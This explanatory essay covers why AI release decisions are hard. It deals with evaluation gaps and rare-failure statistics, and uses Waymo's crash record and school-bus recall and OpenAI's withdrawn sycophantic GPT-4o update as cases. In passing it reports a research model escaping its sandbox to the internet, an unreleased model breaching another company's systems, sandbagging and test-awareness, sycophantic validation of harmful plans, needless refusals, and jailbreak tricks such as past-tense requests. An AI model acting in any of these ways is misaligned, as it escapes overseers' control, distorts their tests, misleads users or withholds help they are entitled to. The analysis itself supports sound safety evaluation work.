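# Why it is hard to judge whether a new AI system is trustworthy and its risks acceptable

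## What must be judged before a new AI system is released

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are programs that can hold a conversation, write software or summarise a contract without a separate design for each job. People in the field call the most capable ones frontier models. When a company develops a new one, its staff test it, put restrictions on it and decide whether to release it.

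Deciding whether to release a new AI system requires both a prediction and a choice. The prediction is about how the system will behave once people use it in ways that nobody could list beforehand. The choice is whether the benefits are worth the remaining risk, which includes considering who gets the benefits and who bears the risk.

Deciding whether to release an AI system requires both predicting its effects and judging whether they are acceptable. Suppose a town's engineers correctly predict that a higher speed limit on the main road would save each commuter four minutes a day and cause one more serious injury every two years. The council must still decide whether the time saved justifies the injuries, which may happen to children who live beside the road rather than to the commuters who benefit. A better traffic model would make the predictions more precise, but the council would still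 have to make that decision. Similarly, a company that calls its new model "safe" is both predicting how much harm it will cause and judging that amount tolerable, and people can dispute either claim separately.

### Trust and trustworthiness

A system is trustworthy if it will in fact do what people rely on it to do, whether or not they trust it. People can get this wrong in either direction. A driver may follow a satnav onto a closed road, and someone else may climb ten flights of stairs for fear of a well-maintained lift. Misplaced trust in machines is known as automation bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes it as a tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. A large number of contented users is therefore weak evidence that a system is trustworthy.

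What would count as better evidence depends on what trustworthiness consists of. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists seven characteristics:

- valid and reliable: the system does its intended job and keeps doing it;
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
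- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from shocks;
- accountable and transparent: people can find out how it came about and who answers for it;
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means;
- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's control over information about themselves;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

The qualities that make a system trustworthy can conflict. A hospital might want a system to spot a rare disease but have only a few dozen patient records to train it on. Removing ages and home towns would protect the patients' privacy, but it might also remove clues the system needs. NIST, which is now revising the framework, warns of this loss of accuracy when data are sparse. It adds that analysis can reveal such a trade-off but cannot determine how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at play.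 Judging whether a system is trustworthy therefore involves choosing between values as well as predicting how the system will behave.

### Why a general-purpose model is harder to certify than a lift

NIST, following an international standard, defines validation as objective evidence that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". A general-purpose AI model has no specific intended use, so it is unclear what those requirements would be. A lift is easier to certify because the engineer knows its load limit and its few possible inputs, the designers specified what each button does, and it will work the same way next year.

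Users can type anything into an AI system, in any language. Bengio and colleagues note that safeguards sometimes fail when a request is in a language that was uncommon in the training data. Many models also have tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, so a mistake can result in a deleted file or an unwanted purchase as well as a wrong sentence.

Long tasks and conversations are also harder to judge, because a danger may not be visible in any single step. In the November 2026 news report *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari gives an example from Anthropic's research. A user presents a romance scam, bit by bit, as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation suggests that the user intends to target vulnerable people.

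Developers keep training models and connecting them to new sources of information after release, so last month's test results may apply to a version that nobody uses any more.

The deepest difference is that developers do not program the system's behaviour directly. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well on an objective that captures only part of what the developers want. Predicting the next word of a text, for instance, is only loosely related to giving accurate and helpful answers. When something goes wrong, there is usually no faulty line of code to find. Bengio and colleagues write that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

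This matters most for *tail risk*, the risk from very rare but very harmful events, such as the one conversation in a hundred million in which a model gives decisive help to someone planning a massacre. A few thousand test conversations would almost certainly miss it, since rarer failures take more trials to rule out.

### From training to release

Developers follow roughly the same steps to release a frontier model, though the details differ and the steps overlap. The main example here is OpenAI, whose *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

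**Training.** The developer's researchers collect and filter data, train the model on it for weeks or months, and then refine its behaviour with feedback. OpenAI does this in sandboxes, computing environments that restrict what a model can reach, with no live internet access. But on 20 September 2026, a research model in training used a gap in the network's configuration to get limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's account. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company itself decides whether to stop at this stage, and it has since built a control that can halt further output from research jobs within 35 seconds of an order.

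**Internal use.** Employees then use the model for practical work, often before the public has heard of it. The model may now have access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, so mistakes can do more damage. OpenAI monitors all internal uses that involve tools. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, may review whether the protections are good enough, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

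**Tests of capability and propensity.** A *pre-deployment evaluation* is a test that informs the decision whether to release a system, such as a set of exercises in finding software flaws. Some evaluations measure *capability*, what a system can do when someone tries to get its best performance. Others measure *propensity*, what it tends to do when it has a choice. For example, a locksmith is capable of opening a stranger's front door but may have no propensity to do it. For dangerous skills, testers often want to know the *uplift*, which is how much the system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools available. If 10 in 100 novices could finish a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 15 in 100 could with the model as well, the uplift would be five percentage points.

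Companies do much of this testing themselves, as Kumari reports, and increasingly use other AI models to grade the answers. Such a grader may pass a response because it contains a warning, even if harmful instructions follow. Before deploying a model named Astra, OpenAI said it would also ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model's hacking skills, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Outside testers can warn of dangers, but under OpenAI's process the company's leadership decides how to respond.

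In **red-teaming**, experts from inside or outside the company try to provoke failures through role-play, misleading instructions and persistent questioning. Unlike a fixed test, a red team can adapt its attacks to the system. It can advise the company but cannot veto a release. The results depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many attempts they get, and Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no problem does not mean that the risk is low.

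Engineers reduce the harm a model can do by adding *safeguards*, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring users, and limiting who gets access. A filter might block instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen that the model would otherwise have supplied. Developers use several safeguards together because each one sometimes fails. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is the *residual risk*, for example the chance that somebody gets a forbidden answer by splitting the question into ten innocent-looking ones.

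Many developers have partly limited their own choices by publishing a *safety framework*, a policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do at each level of danger. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, the same condition applies during development. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In 2026, the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

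"Sufficiently minimized" does not specify how much risk may remain. An *acceptance criterion* does, by fixing in advance the level of risk the decision-makers will tolerate, for instance "no release if more than one red-team attack in 1,000 succeeds". Bengio and colleagues find that the frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power. They also find that there is no established mechanism for checking a developer's acceptance of risk before release, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of risk management into law. Developers also change their frameworks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its own in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

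Safety cases and marginal risk also shape the decision. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a safety case for an office assistant might argue that it cannot make a fraudulent transfer because it cannot reach the payment system, and cite access logs as evidence. OpenAI has recently introduced safety cases. *Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds to what already exists, including rivals' systems. If a free competing model already explains how to exploit a software flaw, a new model that explains it equally well adds little risk. This reasoning is fair for any one release, but if every company compares its system with the others, the total risk can grow substantially through increases that each look small.

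At release, the developer publishes a *system card*, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It might include, for example, how often the model complied with dangerous requests before and after the company added filters. Because the company has already decided to release the model by then, the card helps outsiders criticise the release more than prevent it.

**Monitoring.** After release, the developer watches for misuse, closes accounts and can change or withdraw the model. Nobody can measure *prevalence*, how often a behaviour occurs in real use, until then. An example is three false medical claims per 10,000 conversations. A red team's failure rate doesn't measure prevalence, because red teams choose their prompts to cause trouble. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

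### The evaluation gap, and deciding before the evidence is in

Bengio and colleagues, whose report covers research published before December 2025, write that test results from before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They call this the "evaluation gap" and trace it to several weaknesses.

Many tests have poor *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Models can use shortcuts to find the right answers on multiple-choice exams. Refusal rates are also a poor measure of safety, a criticism Kumari attributes to Anthropic. A model that refuses every question about suicide may score well for safety, yet a person in despair may need a sympathetic reply and directions to human help.

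Even a decent benchmark score may not carry over to real use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Because the researchers altered the models on purpose, the experiment shows that benchmarks can miss a serious change, but not how often they do. There is similar evidence from ordinary use, where a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions found that models with strong benchmark results gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

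Testers also cannot think of everything to test. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense, a trick that is obvious only in hindsight.

The model itself may also behave differently when tested. *Sandbagging* means performing below one's ability on a test, either deliberately or from a habit learned in training. For example, a model might fail a chemistry question in a weapons evaluation but answer it correctly for a student. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. For example, it might notice that the "bank" in its task has only one customer, infer that the task is a test, and follow every rule. Experimenters have observed sandbagging, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment. A good result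 may therefore mean that the model behaves well in general or only that it behaves well when tested, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

More research would help with all of this, but it takes time, and developers keep releasing new models. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may impose ineffective or harmful measures if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for firm evidence. Developers face a version of this dilemma at every release. In 2025, several could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. OpenAI reasoned similarly in August 2026, when preliminary tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. While the evaluations continued, it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter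 security requirements.

Taking precautions because a harm cannot be ruled out seems sensible when that harm would be very large. But some of the burden falls on people who pose no danger, such as a hospital security team that asks how to defend against an attack and is now refused an answer.

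## How many miles a self-driving car must drive to prove it is safe

Self-driving cars are the clearest example of how much evidence is needed to assess the risk of a rare failure. Fatal crashes are easy to define, and there are decades of data on human drivers for comparison, whereas chatbot developers lack such a clear measure and baseline. Even so, test-driving self-driving cars before release cannot show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do.

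### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car makes *n* trips and has the same small probability *p* of failing on each one, whatever happened on the others. Its chance of getting through one trip is 1 − *p*, so its chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how large *p* could still be. The usual convention is to reject any value of *p* that would have given such a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives satisfies

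(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a run of trips with no failures is about three divided by the number of trips. After 300 clean trips the limit is 1%, because a car that fails on one trip in a hundred still has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 300 without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tester can't tell from 300 trips.

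### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as a trial, a fleet must drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, about 275 million, without a single death before its developer can claim with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to do this. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

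One death during the test driving, whoever caused it, raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The required distance is shorter if the human drivers used for comparison have a worse record. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate since 2014 at between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. At a rate of 1.4, a self-driving car would have to drive about 214 million miles without a death.

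All this driving would show only that the cars are no worse than people, and showing a modest improvement takes many more miles. Suppose the cars are 20% safer. Over a billion miles, human drivers would cause about 11 deaths and the cars about 9. But counts of rare events vary by chance, typically by around the square root of the count, so the cars could easily have 12 deaths and the human drivers 8. The expected gap grows in proportion to the miles, while the chance variation grows only with their square root. At ten billion miles, the expected totals are 109 and 87, each typically varies by about 10, and the difference becomes easier to distinguish from chance.

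Kalra and Paddock concluded that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Reliability is easier to demonstrate for injuries because they are more common than deaths. At the 2013 rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, about four million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers.

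The same arithmetic applies to a chat system. If testers run three million conversations and never see a particular failure, they can say with 95% confidence that it happens in no more than about one conversation in a million. But if people hold a billion conversations with the system each week, that rate still allows about a thousand failures a week. To lower the limit to one a week, the testers would need to run three billion conversations without the failure, as many as the public has in three weeks, and check them all. This is why some researchers try to forecast rare behaviour in language models instead of waiting to observe it.

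### Why testing alone runs out

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem long before robotaxis existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered targets as strict as one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of running a thousand computers continuously.

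Butler and Finelli argued that having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote would not avoid the long testing. Independent versions should rarely fail together, but confirming that they are independent would require testing for about as long as before. Independence can't be assumed, because separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They calculated that if a program has run for *t* hours without failing, someone with no strong prior opinion should give it roughly an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify roughly even odds for the next thousand and almost no confidence about the next million. They also considered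 other evidence, such as a careful design process or a mathematical proof, and doubted that it could add that much confidence.

If anything, these calculations underestimate the miles needed, because they assume that the system never changes and that the test conditions represent real use. A million miles in sunny Phoenix provide little evidence of how safely a car will drive on a snowy morning in Denver. And when the developer updates the software, the count strictly speaking goes back to zero, because the new version hasn't driven any miles.

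Few engineers would go that far, and they have a point, since a change to the seat heating is unlikely to affect the brakes. But their confidence then depends on both the miles driven and the argument that the change is harmless. That argument is harder to make when the change affects how the car predicts what other road users will do.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading American robotaxi operator. Its *Safety Impact* page compares its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, those cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

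| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An inflated airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts in the table are calculated from the reductions and the number of crashes avoided that Waymo publishes. Waymo shows its own intervals only as bars on a graph. The intervals here are calculated from the counts and treat the human crash rate as exact, so they leave out any error in the human figures. Compared with the human rate, Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists, and 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes.

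The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%, which is still large. The count of three serious crashes is less certain, because Waymo lists a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time.

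Waymo's researchers wrote the papers behind the method, and journals published them after peer review. The crash reports go to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25 million miles. They found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent car models.

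Research from outside Waymo also supports the company's results, but less strongly. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and humans and finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's results, though its method cannot show how often crashes happen. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road. The large reduction in injuries is unlikely to be an artifact of the method used to measure it.

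Waymo says it has driven too little to detect a difference in deaths, even though its mileage is almost exactly the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. It doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries. If none of its crashes was fatal, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which only matches the 2013 national average. If one was fatal, the limit rises to about 1.7. The national average is also a poor comparison, because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo pools miles from many software releases, because smaller groups would give less certain results.

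Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated a Waymo car in place of each driver involved. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for the kinds of fatal crashes people cause, but they can't reveal mistakes that people don't make, because those are missing from the records of human crashes.

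### The school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive on after stopping for buses, while the lights were still flashing.

Waymo explained the cause in a filing with the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on.

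The first known case of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. In December the company issued a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which formally recorded the software fix it had already made. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. But according to the Austin school district's letter in WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, one car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road.

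Waymo's crash statistics did not show that its cars were illegally passing school buses, because an illegal pass adds to the crash count only if the car hits someone. Waymo's figures to December 2025 show that its cars had driven 10.7 million miles in Austin without a crash that caused a serious injury, and that injury crashes of any kind were 80% below the human rate. Human drivers would be expected to have only about two serious-injury crashes over that distance, so they would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of having none. The number of violations per hundred school buses met would have been a far more useful measure.

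Waymo said that its fix made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Its recall report mentions that the company's Safety Board looked at how often people pass buses illegally, but gives no rates. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week across the country (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). If the old software had failed at one bus in a thousand, about 3,000 encounters without a failure would have been enough to show that the new version did better. Waymo could have settled this question within weeks, unlike the question about deaths.

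The violations continued after the fix, and by late January 2026 the Austin district had counted 23 in total. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, described one in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children in Austin. The car then sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

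Five human drivers passed the same bus, which gives some support to Waymo's claim that people do badly here too, but one street on one morning is too small a sample to establish it. The incident also shows why testing the driving software is not enough. The car stopped correctly, but a person a thousand miles away mistakenly sent it on.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The company replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is good news, but citations cover only the violations that somebody recorded and the police pursued.

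### The average driver and the careful one

Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with that of average drivers, who include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver may be much safer than average. In simulation, Waymo also compares its cars with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. It has no real crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

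Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more demanding. It requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making the roads safer overall. British law on careless driving uses a similar standard, asking whether someone's driving fell below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Twenty years without a crash is no defence for running a red light. The Act still accepts a low risk that a vehicle will break traffic law.

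An accident in Santa Monica, California, shows how the choice of standard matters. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, leaving her with minor injuries. Blad reports that, according to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting her, and a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14. That is a real advantage in braking, but a careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a double-parked car outside a school might have been going slower than 17 to begin with. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars behave around schools, including their speed.

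If the only aim is to reduce injuries, a lower average injury rate can often excuse a new kind of failure. Waymo's figures imply that its cars avoid about one serious crash for every five million miles, and the school-bus violations had caused no collisions when the company issued the recall. If the only choice had been between the fleet as it was and no fleet, keeping the cars on the road would probably have led to fewer injuries.

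The Austin school district asked Waymo only to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, which would have kept most of the benefit of the service, and the district was still asking in January. Waymo's good average safety record was a reason to keep the service running at midday, but a poor reason to refuse that request. Children at a bus stop, unlike robotaxi passengers, have not chosen to take the risk.

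A software update can also spread a fault across a whole fleet. A driver who ignores school buses endangers the children on one route, but Waymo's August release put the same fault into some 3,000 cars within weeks. The average from miles driven before an update cannot reveal a fault that the update introduced.

In May 2026, Waymo suspended freeway rides because its cars were driving into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. More incidents followed in November, including one in which three cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways but let its cars keep carrying passengers on surface streets. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said that nobody had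 been hurt on Route 101, then suspended its freeway service in other states as well. Its 95% reduction in serious crashes did not address the department's concern, because the comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to the freeway.

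## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version did well on the company's tests, and the users who tried it liked it. But OpenAI withdrew it within days of release because it told people what they wanted to hear. The tests had not shown this serious fault, just as Waymo's crash statistics had not shown the school-bus violations.

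Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a single-minded pursuit of human approval. Flattery is its mild form, but according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### How the flattery got in

To make an update like this, OpenAI's engineers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then have it write its own answers, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves.

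The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins, 7.4 to 6.6. A change that cuts the weight to 70% leaves the honest answer ahead, 7.1 to 6.9, so engineers who test that change alone see nothing wrong. A second change of the same size cuts the weight to 60%, and the flattering answer wins, 7.2 to 6.8.

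### Good numbers and a bad feeling

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered risks from malicious users. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version while the rest kept the old one. Those who got the new version seemed to like it.

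Experienced staff also talk to each new model, a practice OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some testers worried about the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, though the company had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI had to weigh these concerns against the favourable numbers. It launched the update because trial users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

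The most basic gap in the launch tests was that none measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged it, and the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the launch process. Good scores in mathematics and coding did not show whether the model flattered users.

The A/B test involved real users, but it measured their approval, which can differ from their benefit. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT he plans to put his savings into a café, and it calls the plan brilliant. He presses thumbs-up. If the café fails a year later, his rating stays the same. An honest list of the risks might have saved him the money but received a thumbs-down. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to judge it in the trial, so the model could be expected to do well on that measure.

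The testers' unease was the main evidence against the launch, and OpenAI gave it too little weight. This is easier to see in hindsight, since testers presumably also feel uneasy about changes that turn out to be harmless. But the vibe checks existed to catch problems that didn't show up in the metrics, and OpenAI could have followed up the warning with little effort by showing the model a few dozen terrible ideas and reading its replies.

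### Five days in April

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon complained. One post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, gave "You are divine and chosen" as an example of the new style. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case that Bloomberg reported, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate feeling hungry and dizzy, and ChatGPT wrote them.

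By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the damage, its engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

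OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an opt-in trial phase for some releases. It also said it would announce even subtle updates, which it had not done this time.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published with GPT-4o's successor in August 2025, reported significant progress on sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the figures. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke flattery, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the new model 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI took these measurements itself. The percentages also don't show how much sycophancy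 remains, since a drop of 69% could take it from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%.

Outside researchers have also found improvement. In a study involving City University of New York and King's College London, GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

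OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company often builds a fixed test after it finds a failure, then runs that test on later models. Such a test should catch sycophancy if it returns, but it offers less protection against faults nobody has thought of.

### Small shares of 800 million people

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the shares of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. The company's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, as Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied the shares by that figure to estimate the number of users affected.

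| Possible signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

If ChatGPT responded badly to just one in a hundred of the people in the second row, who show signs of suicidal planning, that would be 12,000 people a week. An A/B test would be unlikely to detect this, because among 10,000 trial users about 15 would show such signs in a given week, and most likely none of them would get a bad response. Researchers have since tried to forecast such rates before release by replaying past conversations.

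The estimates are rough. Some people show more than one kind of sign, so the rows cannot be added. Detecting rare cases also produces many false alarms, which OpenAI compares to testing for a rare disease. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test catches 99% of the sick and wrongly flags 0.1% of the healthy. Among a million people, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 1,000.

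The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Some people were ill before they used it, and some may have felt better afterwards. To measure its effect, researchers would have to follow similar people who did and did not use ChatGPT, or randomly assign people different versions, and compare what happened to each group.

The figures also don't measure how often ChatGPT responded badly. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's automated tests rated the updated GPT-5 as following the desired behaviour 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose those conversations for being likely to go wrong. The standard for a good reply is also uncertain. Clinicians judging whether replies were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, compared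 with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

### What a safety score measures

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it scored better on tests somebody built. Whether the claim holds depends on the tests' construct validity, or how well they measure safety. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking of any such result what the test measured and which claims that supports. OpenAI's A/B test measured whether a small group of users liked the new answers over a short period. It was reasonable to infer that other users would like the answers too, but not that the answers were good for users.

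Refusal rates have a similar weakness. A test might contain 1,000 messages about self-harm. In 200, the user wants dangerous instructions, and in the other 800, a worried parent asks about warning signs or someone says they feel hopeless. Model A refuses everything. Model B refuses 190 of the 200 dangerous requests and answers the other ten. It responds well to 760 of the remaining 800 messages but needlessly refuses 40.

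If the testers count only refusals of dangerous requests, Model A wins by 100% to 95%. But it also refused all 800 people who needed an answer. Even its 200 "correct" refusals may be poor, because some of those users may be in danger, and Anthropic considers simply declining to engage with a person in crisis a failure in itself.

Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both harmful compliance and needless refusal. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) introduced an index that scores models on both. Someone must still decide how to weigh them. Model B gave ten dangerous answers and Model A gave none, but Model A made 760 more needless refusals. Model A is preferable only if one dangerous answer is worse than 76 needless refusals. Some people would say it is, at least when the answer gives the most lethal instructions.

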